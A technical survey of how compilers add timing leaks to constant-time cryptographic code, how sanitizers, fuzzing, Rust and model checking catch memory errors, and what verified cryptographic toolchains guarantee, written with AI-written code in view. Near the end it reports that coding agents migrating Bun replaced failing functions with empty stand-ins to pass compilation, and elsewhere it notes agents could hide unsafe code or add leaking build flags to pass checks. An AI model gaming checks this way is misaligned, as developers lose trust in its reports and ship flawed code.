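3. A later optimisation turns conditional moves inside loops into branches when it predicts that a branch will be faster. Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, identify this step as the one that breaks the Kyber code.

The result looks roughly like this:

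```
      xor  eax, eax     ; coeff = 0
      test ecx, 1       ; examine the secret bit
      je   done         ; if it is 0, skip the next line
      mov  eax, 1665    ; coeff = 1665
done:
```

In June 2024, Antoon Purnal reported extracting secret keys by timing the reference code compiled with Clang 15 or newer. The C code had not changed, and its output was still correct. Brumley (2026) notes in *SoK* that source-analysis tools correctly classify the code as constant-time, because the leak exists only in the compiled program.

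Small edits to source code can also lead a compiler to add a timing leak. *Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain and colleagues, 2024) examined a masked selection in a widely copied implementation of Poly1305, a message authentication scheme. None of the compilers tested added a leak to the original code, but some did after innocent-looking changes, such as moving the selection into its own function. A coding agent could easily make that change while tidying up.

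Checking the compiled code once isn't enough, because a small change to the source can change which instructions the compiler chooses. In Bernstein's example, GCC compiles `if (x > y) result = x; else result = y;` to a conditional move at higher optimisation levels, but uses a branch if the last assignment is changed to `result = x*y`.

### How often compilers add leaks

Schneider and colleagues compiled eight cryptographic libraries with nine versions of GCC and fourteen of LLVM, for six processor architectures and at up to seven optimisation levels. They used an emulator to record eight runs of each cryptographic operation, with different keys but the same message and random numbers. They then used a tool to compare the branches and memory addresses across runs, and filtered out leaks that were already in the source.

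Of the study's 44,604 tests, each of one operation in one build, 37,818 finished. Among the 5,716 builds that compiled, the compiler added at least one secret-dependent branch in 8.2% and at least one secret-dependent memory access in 6.6%. The leaks affected five of the eight libraries and all six architectures, although 64-bit Intel and ARM processors were less affected than less common ones. The table gives some examples.

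| Source code | Build | Compiled result |
|---|---|---|
| HACL*, masked selection | LLVM 13–15 for RISC-V and 32-bit x86, every level except `-O0` | Branch on the secret |
| The same HACL* selection | LLVM 14–15 for 32-bit ARM and MIPS, `-Os` and `-Oz` | Load from a secret-dependent address |
| BearSSL, masked selection | LLVM 15 for 64-bit x86, `-Os` | Load from a secret-dependent address |
| Botan, XOR with a value that may be zero | LLVM 15 for RISC-V, `-O2` | Branch that skips the XOR |
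| BoringSSL, carry written with `if` | LLVM 15 for MIPS, `-O0` | Branch that optimisation usually removes |

A conditional move isn't always safe. In the BearSSL result, the compiled program uses one to choose between two addresses and then loads from the chosen address, which can leak through the cache. Turning optimisation off (`-O0`) doesn't reliably prevent timing leaks either, because some code, as the BoringSSL result shows, depends on the optimiser to remove a branch.

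Bernstein disputes the study's conclusion that careful source code is an inadequate defence, because several of the leaking examples compare or branch on secrets, which the NaCl library's coding rules had forbidden since 2011. That criticism applies to the BoringSSL code but not to the HACL* selection code, which comes from a library with machine-checked proofs about its source. The HACL* code uses only arithmetic, so programmers who followed the 2011 rules could still have written it. Bernstein's public warning about the kind of shift this code uses dates from April 2024, a year after the version that Schneider and colleagues tested.

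Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz, in *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?*, tested more compilers, but only for x86 processors. Their system, DOCC, runs fast checks first and moves on to slower ones if those find nothing. It starts with timing measurements, then uses traces and secret tracking, and ends with symbolic execution. It found violations in 93 of 127 algorithms and 1,845 of 12,917 test cases.

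Those totals overstate the compiler's role, because many of the algorithms use secret-dependent lookup tables in their source. Results for the finalists in a US lightweight cryptography competition better separate the effects of the source code from those of the compiler. Of 28 implementations, 16 leaked with every compiler, and 11 leaked only with some compilers or options.

DOCC also tested 24 short code samples. Of those that looked constant-time in C, 33% compiled to a program that leaked, while 56% of those that leaked in C compiled to a constant-time one. These percentages are rough because there were so few samples, but they show that the compiler, rather than the source code, may be the reason a binary doesn't leak.

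Even a build option can remove the timing protection. OpenSSL's `no-asm` option replaces hand-written assembly with portable C, and Gerlach and colleagues found that this version of AES reads from tables at key-dependent addresses. The cryptocurrency project Monero used the option and removed it after the discovery. An agent could add such an option to get past a build error, and all the encryption tests would still pass.

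### Turning off the responsible optimisations

Geimer and Maurice looked for the individual optimisations that cause these leaks. They compiled the same code with older and newer versions of each compiler, ran Microwalk on the results, and matched each leak to a line of source. They then examined the code after each optimisation.

BearSSL's RSA code has a routine that reads a table at a secret position by going through every entry and using a mask to keep the right one. Three optimisations could each break this routine.

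- **Loop unswitching** moves the test for the right entry outside the inner loop, so the program skips the work for all the other entries.
- **Vectorisation** processes several numbers at once. The processor has no conditional move for such groups, so LLVM uses a branch.
- **Conditional-move conversion**, the step that broke Kyber, adds a branch to the loop that handles any leftover numbers.

The compiled routine was constant-time only with all three turned off. In GCC, the leaks came from loop unswitching and two optimisations that rearrange branches (jump threading and path splitting). GCC added leaks only to small test programs that used C's conditional operator, `a ? b : c`.

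Turning off these optimisations with compiler flags removed every leak that the compilers had added to constant-time source in the test set. With LLVM, BearSSL slowed by 3.3% on average and MbedTLS by less than 1%. Leaving vectorisation on cut BearSSL's slowdown to 0.8% but left the RSA leak in place. With GCC, the two libraries slowed by 0.4% and 1.1%. The slowdown varied a good deal between operations, so a project would have to measure its own.

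The flags are attractive for agent-written code because they need no changes to the source. But the experiment covered only two libraries and some small examples on 64-bit x86, and Microwalk can miss leaks. Several of the LLVM flags are also undocumented, and a future compiler may add leaks through a different optimisation.

### Protecting selections and comparisons

A more direct remedy is to give the compiler an operation that it must keep constant-time. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* presents one:

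```c
result = __builtin_ct_select(condition, a, b);
```

LLVM normally expands this operation only after it has finished optimising, as Alexandre (2025) explains in *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM*. The operation becomes a conditional move or its equivalent on 64-bit Intel and ARM processors, and mask arithmetic on their 32-bit versions. For RISC-V and MIPS, where Schneider and colleagues found more leaks, LLVM expands it earlier. According to Trail of Bits, the operation stayed constant-time in early tests at every optimisation level covered.

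In December 2025 the change was still under review for a future LLVM release. In June 2026 Brumley described the support as implemented, but cited only the December announcement, so programmers should check that their version of Clang includes it. GCC would need its own implementation.

The operation protects the choice between `a` and `b`, but not the calculation of `condition`. Bernstein objected to a similar proposal from 2018 for this reason, since a compiler may already use a branch to compute `x > y`.

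Bernstein's cryptoint library therefore replaces the comparisons as well. It has functions for comparing numbers, making masks, finding a maximum and similar tasks. One of them returns −1 if a 64-bit number is negative and 0 otherwise. The usual way to write this is `x >> 63`, which has only two possible results, so a compiler can treat it as a yes-or-no condition and branch on it. The library's portable version is in effect

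```c
((x >> 58) + zero) >> 5
```

The first shift gives a number from −32 to 31. The program then adds to it a global variable that always holds 0, and the second shift reduces the result to −1 or 0. C's `volatile` keyword tells the compiler that something outside the program might change this variable, so the compiler can't assume that only two results are possible. On 64-bit Intel, AMD and ARM processors, most of the library's functions use assembly instead.

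The protection covers only operations that go through the library, so an agent that "simplifies" a call back to `x >> 63` removes it. Bernstein also offers no guarantee. The cryptographer Thomas Pornin has argued that hiding operations from compilers is bound to fail as compilers improve. Bernstein replies that tests of the binary will catch any failure, and that failures are easier to fix in one shared library. That answer works only for projects that run such tests.

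The FreeSBee pipeline (Ganz, Knothe and colleagues, 2026) instead accepts ordinary code with branches and removes the secret-dependent ones during compilation. The programmer marks the secrets, and an analyser finds every value that may depend on them. A modified CompCert compiler then produces code that runs both sides of each secret-dependent branch and selects the right result. Compiled this way, a loop like `equal_early` would go through every byte.

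Ganz and colleagues tested the pipeline on AES decryption in a door opener with a RISC-V processor. The original code returned early from a multiplication when a secret-dependent number was zero. Hardening reduced the standard deviation of the running time from 78.8 to 19.3 cycles. In the simplest timing model, the estimated time was 64,100 to 105,600 cycles for the original code and a constant 200,100 cycles for the hardened code.

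Secret-dependent table lookups still affected the timing through the cache. The researchers changed the source so that each lookup touched every cache line of the table, and then found no remaining leak with their statistical test. But the cycle estimate rose to 1,077,600, about ten times the original maximum. Most of the increase comes from keeping a table-based AES design. The pipeline also does not change multiplication instructions, whose timing can vary on this processor.

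### Leaks through division and processor features

KyberSlash, the division attack mentioned in the first section, also depended on the compiler. Many Kyber programs divided a secret-dependent number by a small public constant. Compilers usually replace such a division with a multiplication and a shift, but with some settings they turn the same source into an actual division instruction. Brumley counts the RustCrypto flaw described earlier as a recurrence of this problem.

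Checkers that look only at branches and addresses miss these leaks, which Schneider and colleagues left out of their study. DOCC measures which instructions take more or less time depending on their inputs. Just before each such instruction, it inserts artificial branches and memory accesses that depend on those inputs, so that an ordinary checker can report the leak. In a trial on OpenSSL's code for the old cipher RC5, this exposed shifts by secret amounts.

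Some processors now have a mode in which the maker promises fixed timing for a list of instructions. ARM announced its mode in 2020 and Intel in 2022. Division still takes variable time in both. The modes can also restrict optimisations that depend on data in memory. The GoFetch attack used one of these optimisations to extract keys from Apple M1 processors, and ARM's mode turns it off on the M3. Software has to switch the mode on, so the same binary may be safe on one system and leak on another.

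### Speculative execution

Processors predict which way a branch will go and continue executing before the outcome is known. If the prediction was wrong, they discard the results, but the discarded work can still leave traces in the cache. Suppose a program checks that `i` is less than `n` before it reads `p[i]`. After a wrong prediction, the processor may read past the end of the array and load a secret. If the program then uses that value as an address, the secret may leak, even though the program never reads past the end of the array in normal execution.

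LLVM already has a defence against such leaks, speculative load hardening, which tracks wrong guesses and blocks values that might leak. Priya (2026), in *VellSSLH*, proposes a more selective version for constant-time C code. The programmer marks inputs as public or secret, and the compiler works out which normally public values could become secret after a wrong guess. It keeps a flag m that is 0 while every guess has been right and −1, or all ones in binary, after a wrong one. Before a value v can leak, the program replaces it with

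protect(v, m) = v OR m.

This leaves `v` unchanged if `m` is 0 and turns it into all ones if `m` is −1. In the example, the program would protect `p[i]` before using it as an address. It could leave `p[i]` unprotected if it only added 1 to it and stored the result in secret memory at a public address.

Across 24 cryptographic functions and components, VellSSLH's programs ran 4.03% faster on average than those with LLVM's existing defence. They were faster in 13 comparisons and slower in eight, and the other three were inconclusive. The best-known example, the X25519 key exchange, ran 1.86% slower with VellSSLH than without protection.

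VellSSLH comes with a machine-checked proof that programs its checker accepts don't leak in Priya's model of wrongly predicted branches. The model doesn't cover every kind of speculation, and the proof stops at LLVM's intermediate representation, so later compilation could still break the protection. Priya modified LLVM to keep the flag in a register, because if it were stored in memory, the program could reload an old 0 while executing a wrongly predicted branch and lose the protection. Binary analysis of eight cases found no problem, but it covered only part of each program's possible behaviour.

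### Standards that require variable-time steps

Sometimes the leak comes from the standard that the program implements. Brumley's survey says that versions of the internet security protocol TLS before 1.3 require a program to remove leading zeros from a shared secret before deriving keys from it. The number of bytes left depends on the secret, and it affects how long later steps take. The Raccoon attack exploited this in several libraries that shared no code. SSH has a similar rule but uses fresh keys for each session, and the Raccoon researchers couldn't exploit it there.

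An agent that follows such a standard correctly will write code with a timing leak. If it leaves out the step that leaks, the program may fail to communicate with others, and a functional test may reject the change. Constant-time arithmetic elsewhere in the library doesn't remove the leak. People have to decide whether to accept the leak, change the protocol or limit how the protocol uses keys.

Brumley also found a leak in how OpenSSL and BoringSSL load private keys for elliptic curves. The standard requires a fixed length, but both libraries also accept keys without their leading zeros, and these shorter keys load faster. An attacker would need about 50 measurements against BoringSSL and 10,000 against OpenSSL to tell with 99.9% confidence that a key is short. Only about one key in 256 is short, and learning that a key is short reveals only its leading zeros. Brumley knows of no practical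 attack.

BoringSSL's developers declined to change the code because their constant-time policy covers only fixed-length inputs. A checker that enforces that policy would not report the leak.

### Which build to check

Developers need to check the final binary, built with the compiler, settings and target processor that users will have, because a debug build may have different leaks. Users who compile a library themselves may get a binary that its developers never tested. Schneider and colleagues therefore recommend that each release list the processors, compilers and important settings that the developers have tested.

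Inspecting the final binary can reveal problems that careful programmers didn't expect. In *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026), Javaid, Pasha and Siddiqi split a secret into two random-looking parts so that power measurements of either part would reveal nothing about it. GCC combined the parts again, even though the researchers had put the calculation in a separate function. They found this in the binary and replaced the function with assembly.

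A clean result covers only one build, as with Trail of Bits' analyser, so the check has to run again after any change to the source, compiler, settings or target. Bernstein's SUPERCOP benchmark collection continually runs its timing checker on new software and computers. On one machine, 9,192 combinations of program and compiler passed, 117 failed and 139 gave no result. On another, the checker gave no result 4,828 times, mainly because it didn't support some of the processor's instructions.

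The timing test that an agent's code must pass should therefore run on the release build and treat a crash or an unsupported instruction as a failure. The source also needs its own check, because the next compiler version may not remove a leak that the current one does.

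## What finds or prevents memory errors that tests miss?

Fuzzing searches for inputs that a test suite doesn't cover, and sanitizers detect invalid memory accesses that don't change the output. Languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors before the program runs, and bounded model checking can rule them out for every input up to a chosen size.

### How AddressSanitizer detects a bad access

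AddressSanitizer, which comes with the Clang and GCC compilers, keeps a record called shadow memory of which addresses the program may use. Each shadow byte describes eight bytes of ordinary memory. A value of 0 means that the program may use all eight, a value from 1 to 7 means that it may use only that many from the start, and a negative value means that it may use none. The compiler inserts a check before each read or write. For a small access of n bytes at address a, the check looks up the shadow byte s for that address and stops the program if

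s ≠ 0 and (a mod 8) + n > s.

The sanitizer also puts forbidden areas, called red zones, around every buffer. In the first section's example, a routine copied a name of unchecked length into a 64-byte buffer. With a 65-byte name, the last byte falls in the red zone, where s is negative, so the program stops and reports the line at fault. The sanitizer also forbids access to freed memory and delays reusing it, which exposes code that still uses an old pointer.

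AddressSanitizer checks an access only when the program performs it, so it reports nothing if every test uses a name of 64 bytes or fewer. It can also miss an access that jumps over the red zone into another valid buffer, or one that runs from one field of a structure into the next. Programs typically run about half as fast with the sanitizer, so developers mostly use it for testing.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

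A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, changes them at random, and records which parts of the program each new input reaches. It saves any input that reaches new code and changes it further. For example, a program might accept only files that begin with four particular bytes. A random guess at all four succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time and exits at the first mismatch, the same behavior that leaks a secret tag to an attacker, each correct byte reaches a new branch, and the fuzzer can find each one in about 256 tries.

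Continuous fuzzing keeps this process running as the software changes, as Google's OSS-Fuzz service does for open-source projects. The saved inputs build up over months or years, and the fuzzer can replay them on each new version, so an agent's edit is tested on far more unusual inputs than the project's own tests contain. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (jarred, 2026) describes such a system for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. It has run Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. An agent writes each fix and people review it. But this kind of fuzzing happens after a change has been merged, so it reduces how long an error stays in the code but doesn't prevent the error from getting in.

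Fuzzing can also miss errors for years. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, some in heavily fuzzed projects. One was in CGIF, a library that writes GIF images. Its buffer was sized on the assumption that compressed data is never larger than the original. But the compression method adds a marker to the output when its table of patterns fills up, which can make the output too big for the buffer. Tests could run every line and take every branch without exposing the overflow, because it requires a particular sequence of operations.

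Fuzzers still find bugs that language models miss. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two systems that Google uses on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Over six months, the system based on a language model found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37. Only 25% of the bugs overlapped. In separate experiments, the overlap was about 60%, but each method still found many bugs that the other missed.

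### What Rust rules out

Rust prevents memory errors through rules that the compiler enforces. Every value has one owner, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through references, but no reference may outlive it. There can be many references that only read a value or a single one that can change it, but not both at once. The compiler rejects this program:

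```rust
let name = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &name[0];
drop(name);               // frees the list
println!("{}", first);    // would read freed memory
```

These rules prevent using memory after freeing it, freeing it twice, and unsynchronised access to the same data from two threads. The compiler can't always determine whether an array index is in range, so Rust checks that while the program runs. A Rust version of the name-copying routine would panic (stop in a controlled way) at the 65th byte. An attacker might still be able to crash the service but could not overwrite memory.

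Rust's rules don't cover timing. An ordinary Rust version of `equal_early` compiles and leaks the tag just as the C version does, and the RustCrypto division flaw was in Rust code.

Some tasks, such as calling a C library, need operations that the compiler can't check. Programmers put these in blocks marked `unsafe`. Code in these blocks may follow a raw pointer, which is a memory address that isn't guaranteed to be valid, or change a global variable that other code can also change. The compiler still applies its usual rules to ordinary references inside the block. But *KaPilot* (2026) explains that the programmer takes over responsibility for the unchecked operations from the compiler.

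A mistake in an unsafe block can affect code that contains no unsafe blocks. Much of Rust's standard library consists of safe functions built on unsafe code. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several errors that Microsoft researchers found in the library with an AI scanning system. Some let programs written only in safe Rust misuse memory. In one recurring pattern, unsafe code is correct only if other code does not panic. If a routine is halfway through moving the items in a list when a function it calls panics, the clean-up code may free the same item twice.

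Miri, an interpreter for Rust, can catch many such mistakes. It runs a program step by step and tracks which memory is allocated, which has been given a value, and which references may still use it. It stops at undefined behaviour, an operation for which the language guarantees nothing, even if the compiled program would still give the right answer. Miri finds some errors that AddressSanitizer doesn't look for, such as two references that break the borrowing rules. Like AddressSanitizer, it checks only what the program does in that run. It is also much slower, and it can't run most C code, which limits its use at the boundary between Rust and C, where unsafe blocks are most common.

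### Checking all inputs up to a size

Bounded model checking looks for a bad access without choosing inputs. CBMC does this for C, and Kani, which is built on CBMC, does it for Rust. The tool copies out each loop a fixed number of times, turns the resulting program into a logical formula, and asks a solver for any input that would violate a check. In the name-copying routine, the loop is

```c
for (int i = 0; i < len; i++)
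    name[i] = msg[i];
```

where `len` can be any number from 0 to 65,535. With k copies of the loop body, the solver looks for values such that

0 ≤ i < k, i < len and i ≥ 64.

With k = 64 the solver finds no overflow. With k = 65 it finds i = 64 and len = 65, the shortest name that overflows the buffer. A bound one too small would therefore miss the error. To guard against this, the tool can add a check that the loop never needs more than k rounds. At k = 64 this check fails, so the user knows that longer runs exist.

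Suppose an agent adds a line that rejects any name longer than 64 bytes. The loop then never needs more than 64 rounds, both checks pass, and the result is a proof for all 65,536 possible lengths. Code that reads a message of unlimited length has no such limit, so its proof covers only messages up to the chosen size. The formula also grows with each copy of the loop, which limits how large that size can be in practice. Agents now write proofs of this general kind, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports results for 123 open-source libraries.

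Someone also has to state what a function may assume about its inputs. If a check of the copying routine assumes that `len` is at most 64, it will pass even without the fix, and a caller that passes a larger `len` can still trigger the error. *KaPilot* has a language model write these conditions for unsafe Rust code, which Kani then checks.

### Comparing a rewrite with the original

Moving old C code to Rust removes many memory errors, but the new program must also behave like the old one. Klaus (2026), in *Hardening Linux's C Code*, describes how Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in proofs about software, approached this for part of the Linux kernel. The code reads descriptions that a video camera sends when someone plugs it in. It had contained two serious memory errors, one published in 2008 and the other in 2024. The team used language models at every step:

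1. They copied the C parser out of the kernel unchanged, so that it could run by itself.
2. They rewrote it in safe Rust with the same interface.
3. They ran a differential fuzzer, which feeds each generated input to both versions and compares the results.
4. They translated the Rust version into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved properties of it.

After the team fixed one mismatch, the two versions agreed on all 54,019 generated inputs, which covered 93% of the transitions between parts of the code. The mismatch arose because the test build left out a compiler option, used for the kernel, that defines what happens when a calculation exceeds the largest number that fits. The comparison was valid only once the C code was built with the kernel's settings.

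Matching results show only that the rewrite behaves like the original, so the fuzzer could not reveal an error that both versions shared. The team examined one matching result, a buffer size, and found that it was wrong. The multiplication used to calculate it overflowed for large images, so the recorded size could be far too small or even zero. This could make the driver fail, but it wasn't a memory error, because the kernel limits each copy to the memory it has allocated.

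The team tested the setup by putting the 2024 flaw back into both versions. The parser counts items to decide how much memory to reserve, then writes them, and the flaw made the two steps inconsistent. On the same input, the C version wrote outside its buffer and AddressSanitizer detected the error, while the Rust version panicked.

The proofs went further than the fuzzing by showing that no input leads to undefined behaviour in the Rust version, and that the counting step never reserves too little space for the writing step. In August 2026 the broader claim, that the parser never panics on a valid description, still depended on four unproved statements. The team's first version of the counting claim left out a necessary limit on a running total, and an AI prover found a counterexample to it.

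Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes a similar rewrite of giflib, a library for reading GIF images. According to *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026), engineers used the Gemini model to translate about 3,000 lines of C and corrected by hand some of the translation's handling of pointers shared with C code. The two versions produced identical images from more than 30 million real files. A six-day run of 200 million fuzzing steps then exposed two flaws in the original C, including an out-of-bounds write that an earlier patch had introduced. This testing used thousands of times as many inputs as Runtime Verification tried, but did not include a proof.

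Google then made image decoding faster by removing the sandbox that had isolated it from the rest of the system. An attacker who exploits a mistake in the library's remaining unsafe code now has one less barrier to get past.

### Writing down who owns the memory

C code rarely specifies which function may use a piece of memory and which must free it, so a translator has to work this out. Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* describes CNnotator, a tool that uses a language model to write these rules as annotations in CN, a specification language for C. A simple annotation might specify that a function needs control of the memory behind a pointer when it starts and gives that control back when it ends.

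CNnotator prompts the model to annotate one function at a time and tests each annotation with CN. CN builds memory that fits the annotation's starting conditions, runs the function, and checks each memory access. If the test fails, the model generates another annotation. If CNnotator classifies the function itself as faulty, for example for freeing memory twice, it adds a comment explaining that no annotation could make the function safe.

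OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, succeeded on 28 of 31 functions on the first attempt and on 30 within three attempts. The older GPT-4o succeeded on 65% on the first attempt. The test set was small, included functions written by models, and excluded functions for which no valid annotation exists. Current models would probably do better on the same functions, but large C projects may be much harder.

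CN can also prove that an annotation holds for all inputs. Galois did not use this feature, because the model would also have had to state, for each loop, what stays true in every iteration. A successful annotation has therefore only passed tests, and could still be wrong about memory layouts that the tests didn't create.

### How much unsafe code agents write

Translating code to Rust brings little benefit if most of the result is unsafe. *AdaTrans* (2026) compared its own system with c2rust, a translator that follows fixed rules, and with a language model given no examples. c2rust put 97.94% of its lines inside unsafe blocks. The plain model used unsafe code in only 1.05% of files, and AdaTrans did about as well. c2rust keeps C's pointers, whereas a model can replace them with Rust's own lists and references. Replacing them can change what the program does, so a low unsafe count doesn't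 show that the program still works.

Bun is a large program in daily use. Its developers ran about 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 at once to translate 535,496 lines into Rust from Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. After 11 days the new version passed the whole test suite, with more than a million checks on each operating system. About 27,000 of its roughly 780,000 lines of Rust (3.5%) were in unsafe blocks, most of which were a single line long. Anthropic owns Bun and makes the model, so the account isn't independent, but the code is public and anyone can repeat the count.

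An AI-generated review, Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), sorted 13,365 unsafe blocks by what it would take to remove them. It estimated that safe code could replace about 9,300, while about 4,000 would have to stay, largely because Bun depends on C and C++ libraries. It also listed functions that were marked safe but could cause undefined behaviour. These functions matter more than the total number of unsafe blocks, because callers have no warning to be careful.

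Counting unsafe blocks is easy to automate. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) gives its translation agents a tool that counts the word `unsafe` in each file so they can track their progress. But an agent could lower the count without making the program safer by moving several unsafe operations into one function and marking it safe. Bun's audit avoids this by not counting a block as fixed if a wrapper merely hides the problem.

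The test suite passed but missed 19 regressions, which the developers have since fixed. In one, the agents had copied a line that checks a result and also updates some data. Rust removes that kind of check from release builds, so the update worked in debug builds but was missing from the version that users run. In another, a smaller limit in the new code exposed an indexing mistake inherited from the Zig code. The Rust version panicked, whereas the Zig version, which had no bounds checks on macOS and Linux, would have written past the end of an array on those systems.

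### Why memory errors are easier to check than logic flaws

Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, calls memory safety a universal property, a rule that every program should follow, so nobody has to write it down for a particular project. A sanitizer can therefore detect an invalid access without a description of the program's purpose, and an agent can use the report to fix the code and run it again. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors because crashes and sanitizer reports made the model's findings easy to confirm.

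Logic flaws break rules that are specific to one program and often unwritten. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways for a model to find them. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the results for 21 known bugs in four open-source projects. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had three attempts at each bug with each method. In one setting it received only the source code, and in the other it also received the rule the code broke.

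| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Trying to prove the code correct in ordinary language | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the tool |

Knowing the rule nearly doubled the success of code review and raised the number of successes with informal proofs from 8 to 21. An agent looking for memory errors always knows the rule. But knowing the rule did little for fuzzing on its own, so finding an input that breaks the rule must also have been hard. Newer models are quickly getting better at working out the rules for themselves. Using code review without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

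The study's scoring method shows how hard it is to check logic automatically. The study counted a bug as found if the model supplied an input on which the original and repaired programs gave different results, but an agent working on new code has no repaired version to compare with.

A logic flaw is easier to confirm when it leads to a memory error. The same research found a mistake in the Rust compiler that let a five-line program read freed memory without using `unsafe`. The mistake had been there for more than seven years, according to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026). The compiler accepted the program, but Miri reports the bad access as soon as it runs the program.

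Timing falls between the two because the constant-time rule is the same for every program, but people still have to decide which values are secret and what an attacker can observe. Timing checkers such as TIMECOP also raise many false alarms, whereas an AddressSanitizer report nearly always points to a real error.

Even a reliable check needs safeguards, because an agent can pass it without fixing the code. When Bun's developers told agents to make every part of the program compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which the compiler accepted. The developers then told the agents reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

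## What do verified cryptographic toolchains guarantee after a change?

A verified cryptographic toolchain backs part of a library with machine-checked proofs, which cover every input, not just the tested ones. After an edit, the guarantee holds only if the proofs pass again on the new code. It also applies only inside the verification boundary, which separates the code covered by proofs from the code that people trust without them.

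### Five designs

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. For a multiplication routine in the X25519 key exchange, one line is enough: given m and n, return (m × n) mod p, where p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. The fast program is much more complicated, because a 255-bit number doesn't fit in a 64-bit register. The program may store the number as five 51-bit pieces and carry any overflow from one piece to the next. It multiplies overflow from the top piece by 19 and adds it to the bottom piece, because 2²⁵⁵ and 19 leave the same remainder when divided by p. A missed carry may affect so few inputs that no test ever includes one.

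The HACL* library keeps code and proofs together in F*, a programming language with a built-in prover. Its developers prove that each algorithm is memory-safe and meets its specification. A compiler called KaRaMeL then turns the F* code into C. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) reports that 245,000 lines of F* produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Firefox and Linux use some of this code.

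Fiat-Crypto takes a mathematical description of a modular arithmetic operation, such as the multiplication above, and generates straight-line code for it, which has no branches or loops. Fiat-Crypto's proofs are written in Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant, which is a program for writing and checking proofs. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) reports that Fiat-Crypto's output has replaced several unverified routines in Google's BoringSSL.

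Jasmin is a language close to assembly. It lets programmers control the instructions but still use named variables, arrays and loops, which make proofs easier. Programmers prove properties of the Jasmin program in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography. The Jasmin compiler translates the program to assembly, and its developers have proved in Rocq that this doesn't change the program's results.

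Amazon's s2n-bignum avoids the compiler. Programmers write its arithmetic in assembly, tune it by hand and with automatic optimisers, and prove it correct in the proof assistant HOL Light. The proofs cover the bytes of the finished machine code. Each proof shows that if registers and memory start with certain contents, the routine ends with the right result and changes only what it is allowed to change. AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud division, reports that implementing X25519 and the signature scheme Ed25519 this way took about one person-year.

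A proof that a routine finishes in the right state doesn't fully cover memory safety, as the s2n-bignum soundness document explains. The routine could still read past the end of its buffer and ignore the value, or overwrite a neighbouring byte and then restore it. Since late 2025, the developers have added proofs that every memory access stays within bounds and that neither the instructions executed nor the addresses accessed depend on secrets. These proofs also rule out instructions whose timing may vary, such as division. They cover the functions that AWS-LC, Amazon's general cryptographic library, currently uses. One ML-KEM routine takes variable time by design and still lacks a memory-safety proof.

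libcrux, from the company Cryspen, starts from ordinary Rust. Developers give a function a contract, made up of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result. A tool called hax translates the Rust code and contracts into F*, which then tries to prove that every call satisfies the precondition and every result satisfies the postcondition. For older algorithms, libcrux contains HACL* code compiled to Rust, with handwritten and unverified Rust around it.

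The table shows the level at which each guarantee holds.

| Toolchain | Functional correctness | Memory safety | Constant time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACL* | Source (F*) | Source (F*) | Source (F*) |
| Fiat-Crypto | Generated source | By design: arrays of fixed size, no loops | By design: no branches in the generated source |
| Jasmin | Source, carried to assembly by the compiler proof | Source, carried to assembly by the compiler proof | Source; the proof for assembly covers only an older compiler |
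| s2n-bignum | Binary | Binary, for functions in AWS-LC | Binary, for functions in AWS-LC |
| libcrux | Source (Rust), in verified modules | Source, mainly through Rust's own rules | Source (Rust), through types |

### Types that refuse operations on secrets

A type system sorts a program's values into kinds and rejects operations that a kind doesn't allow, such as dividing a number by a piece of text. To enforce constant-time code, developers can give secret integers their own type. Bhargavan (2025), in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, lists what the Rust version of this check forbids:

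- division and other arithmetic on secrets whose timing may depend on the numbers
- comparing secrets
- branching on secrets
- using a secret as a position in an array

Addition and bitwise operations remain available. In the tag comparison from the first section, `equal_early` compares a byte of the secret tag with the guess, so a Rust version with a secret tag would not compile. `equal_fixed` combines the bytes with permitted operations and breaks the rules only in its last line, `diff == 0`. The programmer has to declassify the result explicitly there, which also shows a reviewer where information leaves the secret part of the program.

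The type check needs no test inputs and covers every path through the code, unlike a checker that follows the program as it runs. It is also stricter than necessary, and would reject the RYDE branch that TIMECOP wrongly flagged, even though the result of that branch never changes.

The ban on division affects ML-KEM directly, since the scheme constantly reduces secret numbers modulo 3329. Writing `x % 3329` may produce a division instruction. Programmers use Barrett reduction instead, which in a typical version calculates

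t = ⌊(20159x + 2²⁵) / 2²⁶⌋ and r = x − 3329t.

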